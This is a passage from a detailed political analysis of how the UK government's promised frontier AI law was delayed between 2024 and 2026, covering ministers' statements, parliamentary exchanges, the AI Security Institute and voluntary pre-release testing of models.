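Starmer gave only a conclusion and part of a reason for it. The full argument would run roughly as follows. A law on AI does more good than harm only if it fits the real risks. Nobody can write such a law without first testing the models and understanding what they can do, and the government does not yet understand them well enough. Voluntary testing keeps the danger acceptably low in the meantime, so the government should test the models before it legislates. Starmer did not state the point about voluntary testing, but the argument depends on it, because if the danger were already great, even an imperfect law might be better than none.

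There is a good case for the first part. Rules written without evidence can burden the wrong companies and quickly become outdated. Clifford noted that developers used 10,000 times more computing power to train frontier models in 2024 than in 2019, and he expected similar growth by 2029. If Parliament had passed a law in 2019 covering every model trained with more computing power than the frontier models of the time, by 2024 the law would have covered many models that no one considered dangerous. Clifford also expected AI systems that plan and act for themselves to arrive "very soon". Tests designed for chatbots might miss the risks these systems pose, so a company could pass its tests and falsely reassure everyone.

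The Conservatives had argued much the same, saying their approach could adapt quickly and would avoid burdens that might stifle innovation. Business groups agreed. In February 2024 the CBI, an employers' organisation, applauded the government for "avoiding the temptation to rush to legislate", Computer Weekly reported. Parliament can reduce the problem of outdated rules by letting ministers change a threshold through regulations, without a new Act, though this helps less if the duties were wrong to begin with.

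But how much the government needs to know before passing a law depends on what the law requires. To set a safety standard, or ban models with a certain ability, the government has to know what is dangerous and how to measure it. It needs to know far less to require companies to hand over their models for testing, which was the main duty in the law Kyle had described to peers in November. Such a law would have guaranteed the testing that Starmer wanted to do first. Medicines law similarly requires companies to test a new drug before they sell it, and Parliament did not have to understand each drug before passing that law.

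"Test first" is a poor reason to postpone compulsory testing, though it is a sound reason to postpone detailed safety standards. Even a duty to submit models needs a threshold, a definition of access and a penalty, and officials could get all of these wrong. But a consultation is meant to answer such questions, and DSIT had just promised one for the spring.

AISI had also been testing models since soon after its launch in November 2023. Clifford said it was the first safety institute to evaluate frontier models before release. If the government had learned too little from fourteen months of work to write a law, Starmer could have said what it still needed to find out.

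Starmer did not name any finding that would lead to a law. In May 2024 the Commons science committee had asked the government to consider the criteria "on which a decision to legislate will be triggered", according to Computer Weekly. The government's reply on 10 January made that question seem less pressing, because it said the government would legislate anyway. Three days later Starmer made regulation conditional again.

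Clifford's plan included a more usable condition than Starmer's, although for a different purpose. Clifford wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped innovation, with figures such as the time they took to decide on licences. If the evidence showed that they still lacked the incentive to help, he wanted ministers to consider a central body with power to let companies trial AI products outside the normal rules. Starmer did not specify what evidence to collect on frontier models or what ministers might conclude from it.

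The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, had found a related weakness in the Conservatives' position. The Conservatives had published a list of questions to answer before legislating. The think tank thought the questions were good but warned that most "will never be answered fully", and asked what "good enough" answers would look like. Starmer's position was more open to this objection because he had no list. Ministers can justify waiting whatever testing finds, either because they need to understand a danger better or because no danger has appeared and there is no hurry. In Munich a month later, Kyle reported weak safeguards without calling for a law, which fits this pattern, and ministers were still defending voluntary testing in 2026.

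The evidence also depended on the companies that the law would bind. According to Wiggin, AISI was still working to secure agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after release. The Commons committee had asked which models AISI had been unable to examine, and why. The government answered that many details of its work with developers were commercially sensitive, Whittaker reports in *Governance of AI*. MPs therefore could not tell how much testing had been done, or whether the developers who held back were the ones whose models most needed it.

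Under "test first", a developer that gives AISI access to its models may be supplying evidence for regulating itself, which is a reason to share less. It also has reasons to cooperate, because AISI's specialists can find flaws it wants to fix, and an open refusal would give ministers grounds to legislate. Clifford's concern about trust also applies, because the law can make a company hand over a model, but it is much harder to make its engineers explain candidly where the model is weak. Ministers seem to have wanted to keep that cooperation, since their January reply described a statutory AISI as leading "voluntary collaboration with AI developers". They did not explain how this would fit with the "compulsion" that Kyle had promised peers.

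The danger of waiting depends on the kind of harm. If AI tools make hiring less fair, regulators can study the results and tighten the rules. But if a model helps someone build a weapon, or escapes human control, the first clear evidence may be a disaster. AISI designs its tests to find such abilities before anyone uses them, which is the best reason to think waiting could be safe. Without a law, though, AISI could only warn the developer and ministers, and the developer could still release the model.

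Fast progress makes detailed rules date quickly, but it also makes waiting riskier, because new models may appear faster than AISI can learn about the old ones. Vallance told peers on 16 January that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI where people use it, but that some of it "relates to fast-evolving technology". He gave that as the reason for binding requirements on the most powerful models, the opposite of Starmer's conclusion.

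## February to August 2025: security, growth and a "comprehensive" bill

Four weeks after Starmer said that Britain would go its own way on AI regulation, his government and the United States both refused to sign the declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. About sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed it and pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

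### The reasons given for Paris

Downing Street said on 11 February 2025 that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. When reporters asked whether Britain was following Washington, a spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He said the government was acting in the national interest, "ensuring the balance between opportunity and security".

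Britain complained that the text was too weak. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had complained at the summit about too much regulation, so the Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit, which supports Downing Street's account because the wording that reportedly troubled the Americans included "sustainable and inclusive" AI.

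But ministers were slow to explain what they would have preferred. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. On 29 April the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer asked which words ministers had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Hansard, 2025). On 24 July Twycross (2025), a culture minister, answered another peer's question about Paris in a letter that repeated the February explanation almost word for word.

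Twycross also added a condition to the promised law, which she said "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". Starmer had said in January that testing and understanding AI would come before regulating it. Twycross's condition made the law's contents depend partly on other governments. The US government mattered most, because most frontier companies are American, and it had turned against regulation.

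### "There is no Bill at the moment"

On the day of the Paris refusal, Vallance gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Jon Pearce, a Labour member, asked him how the AI bill was progressing and whether it would strengthen pre-release testing. According to the transcript, *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), Vallance said the government was committed to a bill, that it would be "limited to frontier AI work" and that he could not give a timetable. Pearce then asked whether Donald Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting. Vallance answered that there was "no Bill at the moment", only "a series of discussions around what it might look like".

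Kyle had described the bill to the same committee in some detail ten weeks earlier. The two accounts are compatible, since a minister can know what he wants from a law before anyone has drafted it, but MPs could now see how little of the bill existed. Vallance also did not answer Pearce's question about whether the change in Washington had influenced the discussions.

He confirmed that AISI would get its statutory footing. On testing, he stressed how important it was that the big companies "want to work with" the institute, and did not repeat Kyle's talk of "compulsion".

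### From safety to security

Three days later, in Munich, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He could do so on his own authority because there was not yet a law making the institute independent of ministers, as he had said there would be.

Kyle explained the new name mostly by saying what the institute would not do. He said its researchers were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", and that they were scientists, not politicians. They would keep studying weapons, cyber attacks and the loss of human control. He also set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

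"Security" therefore still covered the danger that most worried safety researchers. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said other parts of DSIT were handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for technical fixes, and through work on AI assurance, which checks that a system does what its makers claim. But those programmes lacked AISI's access to unreleased frontier models, so a biased model could go through the government's only pre-release tests without anyone checking it for bias.

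The government gave two accounts of how much had changed. DSIT announced in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach from that day. In the same release Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that security "will continue to be a driving principle". The version for MPs was more modest and probably more accurate. The new name narrowed what the public could expect of AISI more than it changed what its researchers did.

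It gave the institute no new powers either. Kyle told his Munich audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access", which ruled out using the tests to keep a model off the market. He also said the government would share the results of its new tests with allies but could not discuss them publicly. MPs already could not tell how much testing AISI had done, and they would not learn what the new tests found.

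In the same press release, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, on using AI in public services and scientific research. The department said it would seek similar deals with other leading AI companies.

### What unnamed sources said, and what Starmer said

On 24 February three unnamed Labour sources discussed the delayed bill in The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025). They said ministers had first intended to publish it before Christmas and now did not expect it to reach Parliament before the summer. A senior source described it as "properly in the background", with "no hard proposals" for its contents. Another said a version had existed for months but its future was uncertain because of Trump, since ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

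These accounts differ on how far the drafting had got, but both fit what Vallance had told MPs, because ministers can set aside a draft and go back to discussing principles. The quoted sources described British ministers guessing how the new US administration and the companies would react to a law. None described an American request to drop the bill.

On the record, a government spokesperson told The Guardian that the government "remains committed" to legislation and would consult "in due course". The spokesperson did not mention Trump, and so neither confirmed nor denied the sources' explanation. Downing Street's earlier statement, "This isn't about the US", was about the Paris declaration, not the bill.

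Starmer came closer to confirming the report three days later, at a press conference with Trump in Washington. Britain and America "take a similar approach on this issue", he said of AI, and "instead of over-regulating these new technologies" they were seizing the opportunities. In the next sentence of the official text, *Prime Minister's remarks at the White House Press Conference* (2025), he said "So we have decided today to go further" and announced work on an economic deal with advanced technology at its core. Downing Street's account of the meeting, *PM meeting with President Trump* (2025), refers to a trade deal "focused on tech".

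In January Starmer had written that Britain need not take an American or a European path. He now grouped Britain with America and presented light regulation as a basis for a deal between them. His objection to "over-regulating" did not rule out a frontier law, since a duty on a few companies might not count as that. But he did not mention Labour's pledge, which had no counterpart in the Trump administration.

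### A narrower target, then a wider bill

By the end of April the law seemed further off. Vallance told peers that ministers would consult "later this year", and that the law would address "artificial general intelligence and the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI", according to Hansard. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that the bill would apply to more advanced AI than people had expected, in which case it might at first have applied to no one. That is a fair reading of "artificial general intelligence", but "cutting-edge AI" could include models that companies were about to release.

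The bill then grew because of a dispute over copyright. Peers wanted the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used to train their models. The Commons had twice removed such amendments, and on 22 May Kyle asked MPs to reject another. He had to offer the creative industries something in its place. He told MPs he regretted the timing of his consultation on copyright and his decision to name a preferred option in it, under which companies could train on works unless the owners opted out. He argued that the amendment was not comprehensive enough. "What I am proposing is a comprehensive solution in legislation," he said, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025).

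Bayo Alaba, a Labour MP, asked when the promised "AI and IP Bill" would come. Kyle answered that the timetable was in the hands of the King and the Leader of the House, but that "speed and alacrity" underpinned every word he said. Another Labour MP, Rachael Maskell, told him that she took "a word spoken at the Dispatch Box as a commitment". He had said he would legislate on copyright as soon as he could, but had given no date. He did not say that the same bill would deal with frontier safety.

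In early June the Guardian reported, citing unnamed sources, that Kyle intended to introduce a single "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament, covering both safety and copyright, and that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech. No minister announced this to MPs in those terms. But on 21 July the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, a leader of the copyright campaign, told Vallance that the government had "pushed back the timeline of the promised AI Bill", and he did not correct her (Hansard, 2025).

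Kyle had assured companies the previous autumn that his bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", but he had now promised something close to one. The broader bill was bound to take longer. A duty to submit frontier models for testing mainly concerned a few developers and AISI, and Kyle said the companies already accepted the principle. Copyright set technology companies against musicians, writers and publishers, who had just fought the government for weeks over one amendment. With both subjects in one bill, the testing duty would have to wait until ministers had settled the copyright terms.

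On 10 June a minister told MPs that a compromise on copyright had to bring all the issues together in "a comprehensive picture" and follow a proper process. As a precedent he cited the Digital Economy Act 2010, which followed a white paper, though he added that most of that Act proved so controversial that it never came into effect, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. The two Houses agreed the data bill the next day without the disclosure duty, but the bill required ministers to assess the economic impact within nine months of its passing, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025). Any copyright law that drew on that assessment would have to wait until 2026.

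The wider bill was immediately useful to Kyle because it let him reject an amendment without seeming to reject its purpose. But it set back the safety measures, which had not needed a copyright settlement.

Vallance's language in July suggests that the bill's scope was still unsettled. He told peers that ministers were looking at "an AI Bill that would go across", and spoke of "a more widespread AI Bill". He may have meant the comprehensive bill. But in April he had used similar words about the most advanced models, because their effects cut across every sector, so he may have been loosely describing the old plan. He did not make clear whether the bill would cover copyright.

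### London Tech Week

Starmer and Kyle both spoke to the technology industry in the second week of June, as the data bill neared the end of its passage. Starmer (2025), in *Prime Minister’s remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, promised another £1 billion for computing power and training for 7.5 million workers. He told the audience that they could put their "fingerprints on what we're doing" by talking to the government. He mentioned neither the AI bill nor the risks of advanced models.

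He did talk about people's worries, chiefly that AI would take their jobs. This "social fear", he said, was "a far greater challenge than the regulatory barrier", though regulation could be a challenge too. Starmer was treating public anxiety as an obstacle to adoption, whereas Kyle had treated the same distrust the previous November as a reason to legislate. Starmer's remedies were training, better public services and the prospect of good jobs.

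The next day Kyle (2025) focused on risk in *Peter Kyle’s speech at London Tech Week 2025*. He said that institutions that become preoccupied with avoiding it "risk resisting innovation", and that their caution "slides into complacency". He criticised a regulatory regime "stuck in the past" and said the government had radically reformed regulation. He gave the example of a government chatbot that began speaking French in early trials, and asked who would have wanted officials to stop at the first sign of trouble.

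This argument is sensible for public services, because a chatbot that answers in the wrong language does little harm and officials can fix it. It does not apply to the catastrophic loss of control that Kyle had warned of in Munich, and he did not claim that it did. Still, he invited companies to train new AI models in Britain without mentioning that he planned to regulate some of them. City AM later included London Tech Week in a list of occasions when ministers had repeated the promise of AI legislation. Neither of these speeches contains that promise, though a minister may have repeated it elsewhere at the event.

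### The written answers

In January the government had said it would hold its consultation in spring 2025. Vallance did not repeat that timing on 24 March, when he answered a peer who asked whether the government planned to regulate AI. His answer, published by UK Parliament, said ministers were "developing legislative proposals" and would consult "in due course". He gave much the same reply on 23 June, also published by UK Parliament, when a peer asked what harm might follow if AI went unregulated.

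The stated purpose of the law had also changed. In a written answer in January, DSIT had still promised binding requirements on a handful of companies. In March the proposals were to "allow us to safely realise the enormous benefits" of the most powerful AI systems, with no mention of companies or requirements. It would be much harder to check whether ministers had achieved this aim than whether they had imposed binding requirements.

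On 2 July Vallance described the government's plans differently in answers to two peers. Asked on what date the consultation would begin, he said the government was "looking at the case for legislation which delivers on our manifesto commitment" (UK Parliament). Asked which body would oversee AI, he said it was "developing legislative proposals" (UK Parliament). Only the second wording implies that the government had decided to legislate, though officials may simply have used two drafts without noticing the difference. Both answers promised a consultation "later this year", which was firmer than "in due course" but gave no date.

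Twelve days later a peer asked about the promised law, wanting to know whether existing rules were enough to govern advanced AI systems and, if not, what new arrangements ministers were considering. In his reply, as UK Parliament records it, Vallance called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most systems, but mentioned neither legislation nor a consultation. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney asked when Kyle would publish a consultation on frontier AI. The reply she quotes in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025) consists, word for word, of the last two sentences of Vallance's answer of 14 July, which are about support for existing regulators, a subject she had not raised.

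A week after the July answer, Vallance told peers that ministers were preparing a consultation, so they had not dropped the law. He said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Hansard. The consultation was by then a year late, measured against Kyle's first promise to launch it "shortly". It did not appear later that year, and in January 2026 the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones was still asking for it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

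### Why the plan changed

Trump's election is the best-known explanation and has the most direct testimony behind it. It fits the unnamed sources' account, Starmer's words in Washington and the hope of a technology deal. Britain would also have struggled to enforce a law on American companies against the wishes of their government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

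The dates don't fit this explanation well. The King's Speech, four months before Trump won, contained no AI bill, and the consultation promised in July 2024 was overdue by the time he did. On 6 November, the day his victory became clear, Kyle promised a law within a year. Wanting to please Washington may have made ministers more reluctant, but the plan was already slipping before Trump won.

Critch and Luke, researchers at the Productivity Institute in Manchester, put more weight on the government's search for growth. In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, they argue that Britain had domestic reasons for light regulation from the start, and they cite the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Chancellor's wider push to cut rules. They are persuasive on the general direction, though they overstate one piece of evidence. They quote Vallance's warning to MPs that over-regulating a fast-moving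 technology will "kill" it, but leave out what he said next: "if you miss it, you have a problem as well".

Growth alone does not explain the delay, since ministers had wanted both growth and a frontier law in July 2024, and Kyle had argued that the law would help investment by giving developers certainty. By early 2025, ministers seem to have changed their view of whether companies would welcome that certainty or invest elsewhere. The explanation that Washington influenced the delay rests largely on the same worry, since the Guardian's source linked Trump to Britain's attractiveness to AI companies, the largest of which were American.

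The bill grew because of copyright, but its first delays came earlier. The promised spring consultation was already in doubt in March, two months before Kyle offered his comprehensive solution.

Ministers were also unsure what to put in the law. Vallance told MPs in February that predictions of when artificial general intelligence would arrive ranged from a year or two to more than a decade. He also said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had startled the industry, had shown there would be "more than a handful of companies" building large language models. If he was right, the manifesto's phrase no longer described the industry, and the law would need a threshold that could cover newcomers. Supporters of regulation also wanted different things. Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI, which went well beyond the testing duty Kyle had described.

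Doubt about what a bill should contain was a reason to consult, but ministers did not do so. Nor did they treat new evidence as urgent. In July the crossbencher Viscount Colville told peers that Google had released Gemini 2.5 in March without the promised safety card, a document explaining who had tested a model and how. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting testing on a statutory basis. According to Hansard, Vallance praised AISI's work with companies but did not answer the question about legislation.

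Fear of losing investment was most likely the main reason for the bill's delay, and Trump's return increased that fear. Uncertainty about what the bill would contain probably made each postponement easy to defend. The delays could continue without anyone deciding against the law, and ministers may have believed throughout that they would introduce it.

### Red tape at Mansion House

On 3 September, Kyle argued at Mansion House in the City of London that Britain could overtake its rivals by using AI to cut red tape and speed up approvals, City AM reported. Regulators including Ofgem, which oversees energy, and the Civil Aviation Authority would get £2.7 million of public money to try out AI systems, and a "regulatory hackathon" would follow. Kyle had taken office facing the question of how to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, but in this speech he promoted AI as a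 tool for regulators. Two days later, Starmer moved him to the business department.

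## September 2025 to March 2026: Kendall's case-by-case approach

When Liz Kendall took over from Kyle in September 2025, she inherited a promised AI law that had no published text, no date and no settled scope. An article on PoliticsHome that month urged her to push it forward. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained in City AM that after more than a year of government there was "still no bill in sight". Kendall never announced that she was dropping the law, but she talked about other things in her first speech on AI and in evidence to two select committees. In March 2026 a peer asked whether her plan was to act case by case, and she said yes.

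### A technology deal and a scheme to relax rules

Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September, during Donald Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum of understanding, so neither side can enforce it in court. The two governments agreed to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy and to have AISI work with its American counterpart on understanding the most advanced models. The deal places no duties on the companies that build those models. It left Britain free to pass a frontier AI law, but gave ministers another reason to avoid one that American companies disliked.

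Some parliamentarians worried about the deal's influence. In February 2026 Lord Rook told Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that he had heard rumours that eagerness for the deal was leading Britain to back America "as the main horse in this race". Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" and listed the other governments he had just met in India (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). Rook had asked about Britain's foreign partners, so the exchange does not show whether the deal affected the bill.

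That autumn DSIT also proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could try out AI products while regulators relaxed particular rules and supervised the trial. Emran Mian, the department's permanent secretary (its most senior official), later said the department had asked AI companies where regulation "may be getting in the way of your growth". The department also asked which rules no trial should relax. Narayan told the human rights committee that the first protections he had thought of were human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. By late February the department had not settled the lab's design.

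The Growth Lab was compatible with a law on frontier AI, because it was meant for products restricted by existing rules, and few rules applied specifically to the developers of frontier models. But Kendall's department consulted on relaxing rules within weeks of her arrival, when it had still not begun the consultation on frontier duties that Kyle had promised in July 2024.

### "That sounds like a no"

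Kendall gave evidence to the Commons science committee on 3 December 2025, a year to the day after Kyle had described his bill there. She said her three priorities were growth, better public services, and online safety for children together with new skills for workers. When Chi Onwurah, the chair, asked where her vision diverged from Kyle's, Kendall said they were "completely in alignment", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). Nobody asked whether that included his plan to make frontier companies submit their models for testing.

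The AI bill came up only in the last few minutes, after the session was due to end. Allison Gardner had been asking about AI assurance, which means checking AI products on behalf of those who buy or use them. Onwurah then asked whether there would be "an AI Bill before we have the assurance, yes or no?"

Kendall replied that it was "not just an AI Bill". Ministers would need measures to get the most from growth and "deal with regulatory issues", and they would take any that were needed to protect children online. She was thinking about "specific areas" where ministers might have to step in, not "a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah said, "That sounds like a no," and called the next member before Kendall could respond. Onwurah seems to have considered the matter still open, because she ended the session by listing the "future legislative programme" among the subjects she wanted a letter about.

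Read literally, Kendall's words ruled out only an "all-encompassing" bill. That term fairly describes the wider bill that Kyle was reported to be planning in June 2025, but Labour's manifesto had promised something much smaller, a law for a handful of developers. Kendall could have introduced such a law as one of her "specific areas" without contradicting herself.

But her examples were about growth and children, not frontier models, and by "regulatory issues" she may well have meant legislation to relax rules, perhaps for the Growth Lab. A minister preparing a narrow frontier bill could have said yes to Onwurah and explained how narrow it was. Kendall instead offered a choice between small measures and one enormous law, leaving out the law her party had promised.

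Reports of Kendall's evidence went further than her words, some more than others. That afternoon, Hersey (2025) wrote in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that Kendall did not expect an overarching bill "in the next session" of Parliament, due to start in mid-2026, but she had not mentioned a session. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), written for public relations professionals, was headlined "AI bill scrapped", although the article said only that Politico had reported that a bill was very unlikely and that Kendall had "all but" confirmed this. The law firm CMS was closest to the transcript, writing in *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) that she "signalled a preference for targeted interventions over a sweeping new bill".

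"Scrapped" was a reasonable forecast but wrong as an account of what Kendall had told Parliament, because she had not said that she had decided to drop the manifesto promise. The difference mattered to anyone who wanted to hold her to it, since a government that has scrapped a promise has to defend that decision.

### How she spoke about chatbots

Earlier in the same session, Kendall had been far more definite about chatbots. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services, supervised by the communications regulator Ofcom, to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Kendall told MPs she had asked officials whether the Act covered every AI chatbot, and they had found that it did not. "If that requires legislation, then that is what we will do," she said. *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* (Hersey, 2025) is devoted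 to these remarks.

Kendall had looked for and found a gap in the law, explained it to MPs and said she would close it. She had not done the same for frontier models, although DSIT had published a description of the legal gap for those models in February 2024.

She also took a different view of evidence from the one behind Starmer's "test first" line of January 2025. Discussing research into how social media affects children, she said a perfect randomised trial would take more than three years and that she wanted to move quickly if she had to. She told the committee that, in science generally, "if you waited until you had perfect evidence you would probably never act". Safety researchers had been making the same point about frontier AI, but Kendall did not apply it there.

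### The written answer of 19 January

On 12 January 2026 an MP asked what progress the department had made on an AI bill, when it would be published and what ministers were doing about the risks in the meantime. Narayan replied a week later that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", according to UK Parliament.

Ministers of every party use this formula because they keep the list of bills confidential until the King's Speech. DSIT had still told Parliament in January 2025 that it intended to introduce binding requirements, without naming a session. The MP had also asked about progress, which the department could have reported without speculating.

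Narayan then wrote that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". Lord Vallance had told peers much the same a year earlier, but had added that the most powerful models were the exception and would face binding requirements. Narayan kept the phrase "vast majority", which implies an exception, but followed it with AISI's research instead of binding requirements, writing that the institute had "deepened our understanding" of the security risks at the frontier.

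He added that the government "will not hesitate to act where evidence suggests that further action is necessary", but did not say what evidence would count or who would judge it. The Conservatives had published their conditions for legislating in February 2024, so Labour's stated position on frontier AI was now vaguer than the one it had campaigned to replace.

The rest of Kendall's answer dealt with specific measures. She said she was looking at chatbots, and that ministers were bringing into force the offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed in the data Act the previous June. They would also make it illegal for companies to supply "nudification" apps, meaning tools "specifically designed" to produce such images. That wording covers apps built for the purpose, but it would probably miss a general-purpose chatbot that people used to make the same images.

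Narayan had given a similar answer on Christmas Eve, according to UK Parliament records. The day after Kendall's evidence, an MP had asked whether the government should legislate on bias designed into ChatGPT, Grok and other systems. Narayan replied that data protection, equality and sectoral rules already applied to AI.

### Red tape at Bloomberg

Kendall gave her first speech on AI as technology secretary at Bloomberg's London offices on 28 January. She presented regulation mainly as something Britain kept light. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) said "we don't stymie business with unnecessary red tape", listing this among the country's strengths alongside its universities and data. She said the government was "tackling regulations that are holding back the safe adoption of AI". Her examples were a drone service that carries blood between London hospitals and a trial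 of street-sweeping robots in Milton Keynes, where officials had removed what she called unnecessary barriers.

AISI appeared in the same list of strengths, described as a "huge advantage" with "world leading technical expertise". Kyle had argued that the institute needed a law behind it, but Kendall described it as an asset that would help Britain set standards and attract business, which gave ministers no obvious reason to legislate.

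Her argument about where Britain should compete also drew attention away from frontier developers. She said Britain should aim to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, rather than try to build data centres faster than America or China. On that view, the government's main job is to help firms, schools and hospitals use AI with confidence, and the most important risks are the ones their staff and customers face, many of which sector regulators can handle.

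Kendall criticised the AI companies' power, saying the public would embrace AI more readily if it benefited everyone and "not just a wealthy and unaccountable few". Her remedy was competition from British firms, backed by £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, and she did not propose laws to hold the companies accountable.

Kendall said the government had delivered three quarters of the actions in the year-old AI Opportunities Action Plan. She did not mention the frontier consultation, which was still outstanding. A day later, Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) concluded that in Britain "a year of promises has yielded little by way of binding AI legislation".

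### Grok, and what firmness required

Kendall confronted only one company in the speech: X, Elon Musk's social network. Users had been using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Kendall said she "stood up to Elon Musk and X to demand they disable" this ability, which was "not only against British values, but against British law".

She could speak this way because the law supported her. Ofcom opened an investigation in January, and the European Union began formal proceedings against X, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Kendall later told peers that Ofcom could have fined X up to 10 per cent of its relevant worldwide revenue or taken steps to make it unavailable in Britain. She said that X had changed Grok and that the government would keep watching. It is hard to tell how much Ofcom's powers contributed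 to the change, because American officials were also condemning X and users had begun to sue Musk's AI company, xAI.

Still, the dispute fits poorly with the government's confidence in voluntary arrangements. xAI had taken part in the Bletchley agreement on testing, but when its product caused a scandal, Kendall cited a statute, a regulator and a fine rather than that agreement. If AISI had found that a new version of Grok could help someone make a biological weapon, she would have had no comparable law to cite against its release.

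The dispute also weakened one argument against a frontier law, that Britain could not impose its rules on a powerful American company. But rules against images of this kind are easier to impose than a testing duty, because the images are plainly abusive and almost nobody defends them in public.

### Narayan sees no reason to change AISI

On 25 February Narayan defended voluntary testing to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before anyone used it. He could think of one clear example, the data protection conditions on automated decisions. He said most regulators check legal compliance after a company releases a product.

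Chakrabarti observed that medicines, unlike AI, need approval in advance. Narayan answered that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". The government had nonetheless built AISI to assess models before release and help developers reduce the risks. Narayan thought this and enforcement afterwards were together "an appropriate starting position".

The comparison with the internet is a good reason not to license every use of AI, but a weaker reason to leave the testing of frontier models voluntary. The government had already accepted that some models posed a different kind of risk when it set up an institute to find out whether AI models could help people build weapons, which it had not done for internet services.

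Onwurah, who attended as a guest, asked whether AISI would be put on a statutory footing. She pointed out that every system in its December 2025 report had been jailbroken, meaning that prompts had got round the model's safeguards. Narayan said the institute was "unparalleled globally" in its access to models before release. He said he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", but would keep the question under review.

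This was a change of policy. DSIT had said in January 2025 that it planned to make AISI a statutory body, and Vallance had confirmed the plan that February. Narayan did not acknowledge the change or say when ministers had made it.

His reason also addressed only part of Kyle's case. An institute with better access to models than any other country's could still lack access to some important ones, and companies can withdraw the access they give. Kyle had wanted a statute partly for that reason and partly to stop ministers from interfering with the institute, which access to models does not prevent.

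Narayan said more about why the government's interest had moved. He described the Bletchley summit as "a very insular, elite conversation", with about 250 people discussing "super long-term risk". He said the summit he had just attended in India had drawn 250,000 people and concentrated on harms people were experiencing now, such as violence against women and dangers to children. He called this "a very helpful shift".

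This is partly right. People harmed by AI today have a strong claim on a minister's time, and few of them attended the Bletchley summit. But "long-term" poorly describes what AISI was finding. Mian told peers the following week that AISI's latest report had highlighted how quickly frontier models were improving at cyber tasks, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

### The exchange of 3 March

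Kendall, Vallance and Mian appeared before the Lords science committee on 3 March 2026. They reached AI governance last, when the session was about to overrun. Kendall first paid tribute to Rishi Sunak for founding AISI. She said it reminded her of NICE, the body that judges which treatments the NHS should offer, because other countries had copied both. No company was obliged to follow AISI's recommendations, whereas the NHS is legally obliged to fund the medicines NICE recommends in its appraisals, a duty Kendall did not mention.

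Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had been a minister in the department under Kyle, then asked the question that MPs had not reached in December. According to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), she recalled that "at one point it was said" that AISI would be put on a statutory footing. She asked whether that was still the intention, whether ministers meant to make regulation of the frontier sector statutory, and, if not, what the institute could do to stop "something that is really dangerous" from spreading.

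Mian, who answered before Kendall, said the government was relying on collaboration with the companies before and after they released their models, and that this had been "very successful so far". Companies responded "really well" to AISI's experts and strengthened their safeguards, Mian said. Much of that conversation had to stay private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive material, but AISI published what it could. Mian said the government would keep checking whether its regulatory frameworks needed strengthening, and mentioned the cyber security bill then before Parliament and the plans on online safety.

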